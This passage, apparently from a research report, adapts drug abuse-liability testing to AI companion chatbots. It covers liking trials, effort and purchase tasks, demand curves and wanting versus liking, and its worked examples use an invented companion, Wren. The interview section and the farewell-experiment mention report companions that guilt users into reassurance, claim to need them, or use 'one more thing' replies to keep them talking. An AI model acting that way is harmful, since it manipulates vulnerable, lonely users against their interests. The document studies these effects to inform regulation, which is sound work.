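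In a second trial, with ketamine as the positive control, Shram and colleagues also tested dextromethorphan, a cough medicine. Its median score was 8 points above placebo, and it failed the third test, for similarity (p = 0.39). American pharmacies sell it over the counter and the government does not list it as a controlled substance, so a drug can fail this test and stay on open sale.

*A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, crossover study* (Carter, Henningfield and colleagues, 2018) compared three doses of solriamfetol, a drug for excessive sleepiness, with placebo and two doses of the stimulant phentermine in 37 recreational users. It tested for differences and did not use equivalence margins. Peak liking was higher with every dose of solriamfetol than with placebo, and lower than with the larger dose of phentermine. The two higher doses of solriamfetol did not differ significantly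 from the smaller dose of phentermine.

The next day's ratings were less favourable, which peak ratings alone would not have shown. Overall liking of the two higher doses was no longer significantly different from placebo, and participants were less willing to take any dose of solriamfetol again than either dose of phentermine. Bad effects, such as anxiety, had grown during the day. About half of the participants reported no overall liking for the highest dose the next day. Their peak liking had averaged 75, but their next-day liking averaged 27 and their willingness to take it again averaged 10.

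Employees of the drug's developer helped write both papers, and Jack Henningfield, of the consultancy Pinney Associates, is an author of both. This is normal in the field because the company has to supply the study, but it is also a reason to read the tables as well as the conclusions.

### A precedent from tobacco

Tobacco researchers have already adapted the design to a consumer product that can't be disguised as a pill. Campbell, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Abuse liability of two electronic nicotine delivery systems compared with combustible cigarettes*, enrolled 40 smokers in an 11-day residential study of Vuse e-cigarettes. The smokers knew what they were using. The researchers used nicotine gum as a low comparator in place of a placebo, and each smoker's usual brand of cigarette as a high comparator in place of a positive control. *Pharmacodynamic and pharmacokinetic assessment of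 electronic cigarettes, combustible cigarettes, and nicotine gum* explains that the usual brand is a good choice because smokers might dislike an unfamiliar cigarette, which would make the high comparator score too low. The drawback is that familiarity, as well as nicotine, raises the usual brand's score.

| Rating from 0 to 10 | Nicotine gum | Vuse Vibe | Vuse Ciro | Usual cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
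| Overall liking | 3.6 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Intention to use again | 2.2 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

Both e-cigarettes scored significantly above the gum and significantly below cigarettes on both questions. Campbell and colleagues, who worked for the tobacco industry, nevertheless concluded that the abuse liability of the e-cigarettes was similar to that of gum. That conclusion fits the amounts of nicotine absorbed but not the ratings. If they had set a margin for liking in advance, as drug researchers do, they would have had less room to choose their conclusion. By contrast, in a later study with the same two comparators, *Randomized crossover clinical studies to assess abuse liability and nicotine pharmacokinetics*, smokers' liking did not differ between nicotine pouches and gum.

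### Turning the design into a test of a companion

The placebo is the hardest part to translate, because any chatbot that replies has some effect, while a sugar pill contains nothing active. In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They argue that a waiting list would be a poor control because it can't separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the effect of talking to one about personal matters. They prefer a chatbot that people use only for impersonal conversation. But in their reading of the trial, people assigned to impersonal topics seemed to do slightly worse on loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use, though most of these differences were not significant. A plain assistant is therefore closer to an active comparator than to a placebo.

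The control also has to be a fair match. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) say in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that a control may need to match the tested chatbot in time, attention, appearance and interactivity. A dull control makes the tested product look more powerful than it is, while a control that contains some of the active ingredient shrinks the difference between them. For a companion, a reasonable control would be the same underlying model with the same name, screen and speed, but instructed to avoid affection, flattery and stories about its own feelings. Researchers could check in a pilot study whether participants find it credible, as *Magnitude and Moderators of Depressive Symptom Improvement in Digital Placebo Arms* recommends for digital placebos generally.

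One matched control may not be enough. *Abuse Potential and Pharmacodynamic Characteristics of Oral and Intranasal Eluxadoline* (Levy-Cooperman, McIntyre and colleagues, 2016) used two placebos in its study of people who snorted crushed tablets, because one drug produced much more powder than the other. The average lowest score was 38 for the larger placebo and 45 for the smaller one. If the companion under test speaks aloud and the comparator only sends text, each probably needs its own plain version as a placebo.

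The neutral range is also a problem because volunteers have to score a placebo between 40 and 60, and a plain assistant that helps someone plan a difficult phone call might reasonably get 70. The qualification phase would then exclude people for appreciating good advice. Testers could ask only how much participants like the chatbot's company, not how useful it is, but participants might not separate the two.

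Dose could mean the length of a session or the strength of the companion's behaviour. Length is easy to assign, and testers have to assign it because participants who choose their own may differ in other ways. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants chose how long to talk, and Ophir and colleagues point out that lonelier people may have talked more. Even when length is assigned, longer sessions will tend to have higher peak liking scores because they include more ratings. With a rating every ten minutes, a person has six chances to record a high score in a 60-minute session and two in a 20-minute session, so the longer session will tend to have a higher peak even if the person likes both equally. Varying strength instead avoids this problem. A provider could test its default settings, the warmest settings a user can select, and a version stronger than anything on sale. Researchers can also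 set warmth by steering a model's internal activity, as in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025).

A positive control needs a record of causing the problem, as oxycodone has. No AI companion has a comparable record because nobody has measured compulsive use for each product. The best substitute is probably a popular companion app whose logs show that many people use it late at night and return after deleting it. A slot machine game has a stronger record, but participants would have to compare winning tokens with being listened to, and it's unclear what a difference between the two liking scores would mean.

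By analogy with the tobacco method, the comparator could be each participant's own companion. That companion would score high, but the second hypothesis would then be too easy to pass, because a new product on its first evening would almost certainly score lower than a companion with a year of shared history. A regulator could include the person's own companion as an upper reference point and still require the new product to score below a fresh account on the established app. The tester would have to freeze the version of that app, since its provider could change it during the study.

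Blinding is less of an obstacle than it first appears, because it only has to hide the label. Participants in drug studies often know roughly what they have taken. In the first esmethadone trial, they rated oxycodone 82 out of 100 for similarity to opioids, and the qualification phase selects people who can tell the positive control from the placebo. Testers could hide a companion's label by running every version on the same screen under unfamiliar names, without telling participants which maker or behaviour the study is about. This would remove the brand, animated face and voice, which may be part of the product's appeal.

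Researchers can't use a half-life to set the washout period between companion sessions. Participants will remember the conversation even if testers erase the companion's memory. A plain assistant may seem cold after an affectionate companion, which would lower the placebo score and enlarge the difference between the two. Balancing the order of treatments spreads this effect across them but doesn't remove it. Shram and colleagues tested for carryover from one treatment to the next and planned to analyse only the first session if they found a strong effect. Companion researchers could do the same, but they would need many more participants because they could no longer compare each person with themselves.

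### Who should take part

A study that applied the drug rules directly would recruit adults who already use companions for enjoyment, exclude those who can't control their use, and keep only those who like the comparator at least 15 points more than the plain assistant. In the solriamfetol study, 107 people started the qualification phase and 43 entered the main study. This selection, especially the last condition, biases the sample toward people who are susceptible to this kind of product. That is sensible for a safety test, but it means the average scores aren't estimates for the public.

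The exclusions undermine the test's purpose, because researchers turn away many of the people a regulator worries about. Drug testers accept this for ethical reasons. The College on Problems of Drug Dependence's *Policy on Administering Drugs with Abuse Potential in Human Research* (2018) says that researchers should screen out anyone the drug is likely to harm, obtain consent only from people competent to give it, use the smallest amount that answers the question, and pay participants fairly without undue inducement. According to the policy, participation is unlikely to create or worsen a drug problem, because doses are limited and the setting is controlled. It cites studies in which participants did not drink more or use more drugs afterwards.

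That reassurance applies less well to companions. Participants who discover a companion in a laboratory can download it as soon as they leave, while oxycodone would be hard for them to buy. The problem is most serious for lonely people, who may have the most to gain from a companion and also the most to lose if researchers introduce one and then take it away. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people described companions that said they needed their users and made them feel responsible for the companion's wellbeing. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. For someone in that position, a washout period could feel like abandoning a partner for the sake of an experiment.

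Excluding lonely people altogether would also be hard to defend, since the product will reach them anyway. Researchers could start with experienced adults who are not lonely, and enrol lonely adults only if the first results are mild. The second group would need shorter sessions, a clear statement of when access will end, and a person to talk to afterwards. Erasing the test companion's memory after each session would reduce the chance of a lasting bond, though it would make the product less like the one on sale.

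The case against enrolling minors is stronger. They can't give full consent, many have never used a companion, and the study tests whether the product is hard to leave. Yet teenagers are among the heaviest users, and adult scores may not predict theirs. A regulator could require a stricter margin for any companion open to minors, or assume that a companion that fails in adults is unsuitable for minors too. But a product that appeals to 14-year-olds and bores adults would pass under either rule. Regulators would have to catch it by inspecting its design and monitoring what happens after release.

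### An invented example

Suppose Wren, the imaginary companion from the feature list, goes through such a study. Mean peak liking is 52 for the plain assistant, 74 for the comparator app and 66 for Wren, and each difference has a standard error of 3. These numbers are invented, but the margins come from the esmethadone study.

| Hypothesis | Difference | Required | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
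| Comparator above plain assistant | 74 − 52 = 22 | More than 15 | 0.01 | Shown |
| Wren below comparator | 74 − 66 = 8 | More than 0 | 0.004 | Shown |
| Wren similar to plain assistant | 66 − 52 = 14 | Less than 11 | 0.84 | Not shown |

In the first row, the difference of 22 is 7 points, or 2.33 standard errors, above the margin. If the true difference were only 15, chance would produce a result at least that high about 1% of the time, so the study is valid. People like Wren less than the comparator, but Wren's maker has not shown that Wren resembles a plain assistant. With a standard error of 3, Wren would have needed a mean of about 58 or lower to pass.

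The data don't prove that Wren exceeds the margin either, because the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the plain assistant runs from about 8 to 20 points, which includes the 11-point margin. The maker fails because it bears the burden of proof. Even if the true lead were only 8 points, a study of this size would fail to meet the standard about three times in four, so the maker would have good reason to pay for a larger one.

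Averages can also hide the people who like a companion most. Suppose that of 45 participants, 30 liked Wren exactly as much as the plain assistant and 15 liked it 42 points more. The mean difference is still 14 and the standard error is still about 3. But a sign test would count 30 people below the margin and 15 above it, so Wren would pass as similar to the plain assistant (p of about 0.02) even though a third of the participants rated it 94 out of 100. A rule for companions should specify the statistical test as well as the margin, and should probably limit the share of users with very high scores.

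The only justification for using a margin of 11 here is convenience. It came from drug studies, and the FDA says that margins differ even between classes of drug. To set a margin for companions, researchers would have to run the same test on several products that almost nobody finds hard to leave and measure how much their scores normally vary.

### Liking and quality

A critic could say that Wren failed because it is a good product. People also like good teachers and good films, and a regulator who marks down a companion for being liked would reward dull products. This objection is stronger for companions than for drugs, because a companion's purpose is enjoyment.

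Some evidence suggests that liking and loss of control go together. In *Foods are differentially associated with subjective effect report questions of abuse liability* (Schulte, Smeal and Gearhardt, 2017), 501 adults rated 30 foods on questions adapted from drug research. The researchers sorted the foods into two groups by liking and pleasure, then again by how out of control people felt while eating them, and 27 of the 30 foods fell into the corresponding group both times. Pizza and chocolate were high on both. Chicken was well liked without much loss of control, while nuts and granola showed the reverse. But the same people answered both questions in one online survey, so a general fondness for a food could have influenced both answers, and nobody observed them eating.

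*The abuse potential of lemborexant, a dual orexin receptor antagonist* (Moline, Asakura and colleagues, 2023) argues that human abuse potential (HAP) studies probably overestimate abuse more often than they underestimate it. Recreational users liked the sleeping pill suvorexant about as much as zolpidem, an older one, but most posts about suvorexant in online drug forums discussed sleep, and some called it useless for getting high. Diphenhydramine, an over-the-counter sleep aid, also gets raised liking scores and is not a controlled drug. Forum posts are weak evidence, and several of the paper's authors worked for Eisai, which makes a competing pill of the same type as suvorexant. The argument is still plausible, because people who like a drug when they get it free in a laboratory may not think it worth seeking out.

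Measuring liking can also miss a problem. In the farewell experiments, the "one more thing" reply kept people in the conversation without raising their expected enjoyment, so a HAP study of that companion might have found nothing unusual.

The standard reply to the critic is that liking is only one of several tests, and dextromethorphan shows that a raised score doesn't by itself determine how a drug is regulated. This is a good defence of drug regulation, but it is weaker for companions because the other tests for them are much less developed, and a regulator with only one number will be tempted to rely on it.

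A better use of the design is to compare two versions of the same companion. Researchers could run Wren with and without its morning message, or with and without its long memory, and change nothing else. Both versions would be equally witty and give equally good advice, so any difference in scores would come from the feature. If people liked both versions equally but said the next day that they were keener to return to the one with the feature, the feature would be bringing them back for some reason other than pleasure. Saying so takes little effort, so a stronger test would require them to give something up to return.

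## Measuring how much effort and money users will give for access

Pharmacologists also measure how much animals and people will do to obtain a drug, and the results often differ from ratings of liking. According to the review *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder*, treatment changes volunteers' reports of how a drug feels more easily than it changes their drug-taking, and the reports often predict drug-taking poorly. The equivalent test for an AI companion measures how much users will work, wait or pay for the next conversation.

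### Pressing a bar for a drug

In a self-administration test, a rat presses a lever first for food, then for a known drug of abuse and finally for the new drug. During the food stage, each press initially earns a reward, and researchers then raise the requirement to ten presses, a schedule called fixed ratio 10 (FR10). Before testing the new drug, they also run sessions in which pressing delivers only the vehicle, the inactive liquid that carries the drug, to check that the rat presses less. They judge the new drug against the rate of pressing for the vehicle.

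The FDA wants the drug injected into a vein so that the rat feels the effect immediately and connects it with pressing the lever. Each dose should be only a fraction of the equivalent human treatment dose, because a full dose might satisfy the rat after one reward, and it would stop pressing. As in a human abuse potential (HAP) study, the experiment needs a positive control to show that the test works.

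The test misses some drugs that people use for pleasure. Animals don't usually self-administer hallucinogens that act on the brain's 5-HT2A serotonin receptors, and they take cannabinoids only under limited conditions. The FDA allows a company with a similar drug to argue that the test is unsuitable, but its draft guidance on psychedelics applies the usual testing principles to novel ones, according to *Mind the gap!*. A test of companions could also miss some of people's desire for access, because someone who badly wants to talk to a companion at night after an argument may do very little work for it in a laboratory in the afternoon.

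### Raising the price until the animal stops

An FR10 schedule, which requires ten presses per reward, tests whether a rat will work for a drug. A progressive-ratio schedule measures how hard the rat will work by raising the requirement after every reward until it gives up. In *AM6527, a neutral CB1 receptor antagonist, suppresses opioid taking and seeking*, rats had to press once for the first infusion of cocaine or heroin, then 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 times, and so on up to 603. The breakpoint was the largest requirement a rat completed before an hour passed without another infusion.

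The FDA's guidance nevertheless says that final testing should use FR10, not a progressive ratio or a larger fixed one, but doesn't explain why. The likely reason is that the agency only needs to know at this stage whether the drug is rewarding at all, and a standard schedule makes studies from different companies easier to compare. A breakpoint also depends on the size of each dose and how steeply the requirement rises, and a stimulant can raise the breakpoint simply by making the animal more active.

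An experiment in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* shows how much the schedule matters. Twenty-nine rats worked for cocaine on some days and for saccharin-sweetened water on others. When one press earned one reward, most rats took the maximum of 30 rewards per session, so the schedule couldn't distinguish the two. On a progressive ratio, the breakpoint for cocaine was twice as high as for sweet water. But the paper concluded that cocaine ranked low when the rats had to choose between the two, the opposite of the order that measuring only effort would have given.

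Researchers therefore also use choice procedures, in which two rewards are available at once. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* reviews their use in studying how an animal's surroundings, as well as the drug itself, affect drug-taking. For a person using an AI companion, the surroundings include whether anyone else is available to talk.

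### Human volunteers and money

In laboratory studies, human volunteers can also work for drugs, earning a quantity of a drug by clicking a computer mouse a set number of times. The multiple choice procedure is quicker. A volunteer chooses repeatedly between the drug and a sum of money that grows with each question. The sum at which the volunteer switches to the money is the crossover point, and a higher one means the drug is more reinforcing. Researchers can make the choices real by picking one at random and carrying it out.

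A purchase task collects more information without giving anyone a drug. Volunteers say how much they would buy at each of a series of prices. In the opioid version described in *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management*, the prices run from $0 to $30. Researchers plot the answers as a demand curve and read from it the amount a person would take if the drug were free, the price at which they would stop buying (again called the breakpoint), the most they would spend, and the price at which their spending would peak. They also calculate elasticity, or how strongly buying responds to price.

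To summarise the whole curve, researchers often fit the exponentiated demand equation, which *The Blinded-Dose Purchase Task* applied to cocaine, methamphetamine and alcohol:

Q = Q₀ · 10^(k(e^(−α·Q₀·C) − 1))

- Q is the quantity a person buys at price C.
- Q₀ is the quantity the person takes when the price is zero or close to it.
- k is the range of consumption in powers of ten. If k is 2, the curve can fall to a hundredth of Q₀ but no further.
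- α is the rate at which demand becomes more sensitive to price. A smaller α means that demand holds up better.
- e is Euler's number, about 2.718.

An earlier version of the equation uses the logarithm of Q, which is undefined when Q is zero. *Use of the Exponential and Exponentiated Demand Equations* explains that researchers who used this version had to replace zeros with other values, while the exponentiated form keeps them. The zeros are worth keeping because a person's refusal to pay anything for a companion is informative.

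Suppose Ana and Ben each have ten conversations a day with a free companion, and k is 2. Ana's α is 0.005 and Ben's is 0.01. If each conversation costs Ana 5 units, α·Q₀·C is 0.25 and e^(−0.25) is about 0.779. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 2 gives −0.442. Ten to that power is 0.361, so her ten conversations a day fall to about 3.6.

| Price per conversation | Ana's conversations a day | Ana's spending | Ben's conversations a day | Ben's spending |
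|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 16.3 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

Ana and Ben would look the same in the usage logs of a free service. Once access has a price, Ana uses the service as much as Ben would at half that price, and her spending peaks at about 18 units a day, compared with 9 for him. Her demand is more persistent, but we can't tell why from the equation. She might be richer or lonelier than Ben, or she might find it harder to stop.

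The α values of two curves are comparable only if both use the same k. *The Blinded-Dose Purchase Task* used a k of 4.05 for cocaine and 1.86 for methamphetamine, so comparing the two drugs by α would require refitting both curves with a shared k. The equation also never reaches zero, so researchers have to take the breakpoint directly from the answers. A regulator who used demand curves for companions would need to set k, the prices and the rule for discarding careless answers in advance. *The Blinded-Dose Purchase Task* flagged people who bought over 20% more after a price rise, or who stopped buying at one price and started again at a higher one.

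### Experiments on phones and social media

Researchers can measure how much people value access without charging them for it. In *Labor/leisure decisions in their natural context*, participants could switch freely between their own smartphone and a dull memory task that paid them for good performance, so each minute on the phone meant giving up some pay. The researchers changed the pay, and they lowered the phone's value by turning on airplane mode, which cut off the internet.

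In *Digital addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe the best-known field experiment, their 2020 study of about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit formation, in which using a product now increases later use, and a self-control problem, in which people plan to cut down and then don't.

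To measure habit formation, the researchers paid one randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour its members cut from their app use over three weeks. The bonus worked as a price, since an hour on Instagram now cost $2.50 in lost payment. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If use in one week had no effect on use in the next, the difference should have disappeared when the payments stopped.

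To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Using the feature was optional and unpaid, but 89% of the group used it, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for limits, so this is hard to explain if participants were content with their habits.

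Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The limits reduced use by less than half that amount, so the rest of the estimate depends on the model. The effect also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

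The sample wasn't representative, and the study took place during the pandemic, before short videos became so common. Researchers also guided people through setting their limits, which probably had more effect than a feature hidden in a menu would. Still, this is the closest anyone has come to measuring the share of a digital habit that its users don't want. The apps can still be valuable to these users. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of what social media is worth to its users.

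Another field experiment, reported in *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage* (Timko and Adena, 2026), found that adding behavioural design elements to an app doubled the time people spent on it. When users could easily adjust those elements, they spent less time on the app but were willing to pay more for it. A regulator who measured only time spent would have wrongly concluded that users preferred the version they valued less.

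### The nearest studies of chatbots

No study published by December 2026 appears to have given companion users a progressive ratio or purchase task. The closest is *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025), in which 420 university students in Bogotá completed a multiple choice procedure. They made hypothetical choices between using AI applications such as ChatGPT for one, two or four weeks and taking between 10,000 and 100,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.41 to $24.12) to go without them. Half of the questions offered the money immediately and half after three months.

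The average crossover point for immediate money was about 3,500 pesos for one week, and it fell to about 1,700 for four weeks. Both figures are below the smallest sum on offer, which suggests most students took the money at the first opportunity. The fall is odd, because giving up AI for four weeks includes giving it up for one. In earlier studies of social media, people wanted more money to give it up for longer. The paper suggests students value AI mainly for its immediate usefulness, but some may not have thought hard about imaginary offers. Crossover points had no significant relationship with scores on a questionnaire about AI dependence, so the study gives little reason to treat this measure as a test of dependence. The study also covered general chatbots rather than AI companions, and it had no placebo.

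A similar but much larger survey, *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), offered each of 1,908 American users a hypothetical payment, chosen at random between $1 and $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. The estimated median sum they required was about $11, but the mean was $124.50 because a minority wanted very large sums, and 12% refused even $500. These figures cover every use of AI, including work. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis leaves out "digital addiction". The sums may therefore partly reflect dependence rather than benefit, as they might if smokers were asked to give up cigarettes for a month.

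When researchers ask about emotional support separately, people state low prices. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median amount people would pay each month for AI help with mental health and emotional support was $2, compared with $8.99 for help at work. The median may not reflect what attached users would pay, because they are a small part of any general sample. People may also state low prices because they feel that comfort shouldn't cost money.

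In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of economic and social decisions, some with advice from a chatbot, and offered them an incentivised choice about whether to use the same chatbot again. Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable. Demand for it was also slightly lower, though the evidence for that difference was weak. The participants wanted advice rather than company, so the result may not apply to companions, but it is evidence against the assumption that more flattery always makes a chatbot harder to leave.

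### A version for companions

A tester could run a self-administration study of Wren, the imaginary companion from earlier examples, in much the same order as the drug version. Volunteers would first do a dull task, such as copying strings of random letters, for small payments until they were used to it. They would then do the task to earn conversations with an established companion app, which serves as the known drug, and with a plain assistant, the vehicle. If they worked clearly harder for the app than for the assistant, the tester would replace the app with Wren.

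Each reward should be small, for the same reason that a rat in a drug study gets only a fraction of a dose at a time. A volunteer who earned a whole evening of conversation at once would have no reason to work again, and the study would measure very little. Five minutes might be about right, with the same conversation continuing each time the volunteer earns more.

With a fixed ratio, the volunteer might copy ten strings for each five-minute conversation. With a progressive ratio, the tester could use the series from the rat experiments, starting at one string and continuing until the volunteer stops. If a string takes five seconds to copy, the tenth conversation requires 32 strings, or under three minutes of work. The fifteenth requires 95 strings, or about eight minutes of work for five minutes of talk. Most people would probably stop before then because they were tired or had said what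 they wanted to. The tester can estimate how much of the stopping has nothing to do with Wren by comparing the results with those for the plain assistant.

Volunteers can pay or wait for access instead of copying, but each method has its own bias. A price of $2 deters a student more than a surgeon, and a 20-minute wait hardly deters someone with nothing else to do. Copying is easier for people who type quickly. Comparing each volunteer's demand for Wren with their own demand for the plain assistant removes most of this bias, because their income and typing speed are the same in both cases. Waiting is perhaps the most realistic method, but volunteers would need somewhere to wait without their phones.

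Testers need to choose the alternative activity as carefully as the price. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with a companion helped less than daily texting with a human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. A companion will therefore look more compelling when the alternative is a video than when it is a person. If a regulator let each company choose its own alternative, many would probably choose strong ones to make their companions look less compelling.

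*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a workable model for the human option. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the two for five minutes of text chat, then asked which they would choose next time. Among people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

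About two-thirds of participants had chosen the AI at the outset, so most of the gap seems to come from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so, rather than from five minutes with an AI creating a preference for it. They found the strangers less judgmental than they had expected. The same paper reports a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which daily conversations shifted preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

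Participants in these experiments did not have to give up anything for either option. A tester could make them wait ten minutes for the human but not for the AI, then reverse the delays. Comparing the two arrangements would show how much of the preference for AI is a preference for not waiting.

### Separating value from loss of control

The objection that a liking test penalises good products also applies to tests of effort. A father might copy letters for an hour to get five minutes on the phone with his daughter.

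Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish real value from loss of control. In their terms, a feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it but use it in the moment anyway. A merely engaging feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. A tester can apply this distinction by offering the same choice twice. On Sunday, volunteers say how many conversations they want to earn on Tuesday evening, at two minutes of work each. On Tuesday evening, they earn as many as they like. The following averages are invented.

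| Option | Conversations planned on Sunday | Conversations bought on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assistant | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chat with a human volunteer | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Wren | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Volunteers planned more conversations with Wren than with anyone else, which is evidence that they value it. They then bought three more than they had planned, about 43% of the Tuesday total, while buying nearly what they had planned of the other two options. A better product would raise both planned and unplanned purchases, whereas one that people find hard to stop using would mainly raise the unplanned ones.

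The gap may only reflect a bad Tuesday, and averaging over several evenings would remove much of that noise. The tester should also offer volunteers a lock that enforces Sunday's plan and see how many take it. Volunteers who buy seven conversations and pay for the lock are indicating that they didn't want the extra three, while those who buy seven and refuse it may just have been poor at predicting what they would enjoy. Some people who need a lock won't ask for one because they underestimate their future use, as participants did in the social media experiment.

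Hypothetical prices are a more practical problem. They are useful for studying alcohol, where demand in imaginary purchases tracks what people choose to drink in a laboratory and is associated with alcohol problems even after accounting for the amount consumed. But drinkers know what a drink costs, while many companion users have never paid for a conversation. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a quarter of AI users said they had access to a paid subscription. New England Public Media (2026) reported that bank transactions suggest only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. Both figures can be right, because they measure different groups and employers pay for many subscriptions. Together they show that most people have little practice in putting a price on AI.

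*PRISM-X* (2026) measured what participants would pay for AI models using a method that rewards honest answers. After each of four conversations with different models, participants stated the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The researchers then picked one model at random. If the participant had bid at least what the service cost to provide, they bought access at that cost. Otherwise, no sale took place. Suppose a week is worth $4 to someone. If they bid $6, they might have to pay $5, and if they bid $2, they might miss a chance to buy at $3, so their best bid is $4. A companion study could use the same rule with minutes of copying instead of dollars.

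Demand for a companion also depends on what other company the user has. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), users described AI as a stand-in for human connection when they had nobody to turn to. Someone who lives alone in a village may work harder for access to the same companion than a student in a shared house does. A high breakpoint would then partly measure the user's isolation.

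Testers can measure whether human chat substitutes for Wren by increasing the work required for Wren while keeping the work required for human chat constant. *Demand for heroin in rats* describes the calculation, which plots the logarithm of how much the animals take of the reward whose work requirement stays constant against the logarithm of the work required for the other reward. An upward slope means that one reward substitutes for the other. If the work required for Wren doubles from two minutes to four, and volunteers increase their human chats from 1.0 to 1.4 an evening, the slope is about 0.5. A slope near zero would be more worrying if the volunteers kept working for Wren, because it would mean that they wanted Wren in particular and not just company.

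A second approach is to randomly assign volunteers to evenings with or without free human chat. If demand for Wren falls sharply when people are available, a regulator has less reason to restrict Wren and more reason to worry about users' lack of company. But the product may contribute to that lack. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the sample had dropped out, and people who were already withdrawing from others may have been the ones who kept using the service. If the link is causal, though, a companion can increase demand for itself by reducing users' contact with other people, and a one-evening study would miss that effect.

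## Measuring liking and wanting over weeks of use

Tests of liking and effort usually take a few sessions, so they can't show how people's feelings about a product change with repeated use. According to one of the best-known theories of addiction, people come to want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. If the same happens with AI companions, a test on the first evening would measure how pleasant a companion is but not how hard it will be to give up.

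The study closest to an abuse liability trial of an AI companion followed about 2,000 British adults for four weeks as they used a chatbot whose warmth the researchers had set at one of five levels. Its main idea comes from drug research.

### Why wanting and liking can separate

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, list facts this view doesn't explain: nicotine is addictive without being strongly pleasurable, cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, and people who have got through withdrawal often relapse months later. The two psychologists proposed an alternative, incentive sensitisation theory, in 1993.

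Liking is the pleasure an experience gives while it lasts, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks to mean specifically the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts through the brain's dopamine system, rather than a conscious wish. This pull comes in bursts when a person meets a cue, and it can affect behaviour without the person noticing.

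The theory combines three findings. First, repeated but intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system in vulnerable people react more strongly to the drug and its cues, which is called sensitisation. Second, this change can last for years after the person stops using the drug. Third, dopamine produces wanting but not liking, which depends on smaller and more fragile brain systems, as *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* summarises. Wanting should therefore grow with use, whether or not liking changes.

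Much of the early evidence came from rats, whose faces show whether they enjoy a taste. Like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet things and gape at bitter ones. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas, rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still reacted with normal pleasure to a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no more signs of pleasure. In another experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, a region that engages the same system, when rats encountered a rod that gave mild shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

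There is also evidence from people. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but patients rate the taste of a milkshake as highly as other people do. Some Parkinson's medications stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. Some patients also take far more of their medication than prescribed, though they don't like it any more than other patients do.

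The most useful study for designing a test followed drinkers for ten years. Those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more as the years passed, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Robinson and Berridge's theory requires only that wanting outgrow liking, so a test that checks for falling enjoyment will miss some of the people it should find. Robinson and Berridge accept some blame for the common but mistaken belief that the theory requires liking to fall, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed it falling.

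### Gambling and the critics

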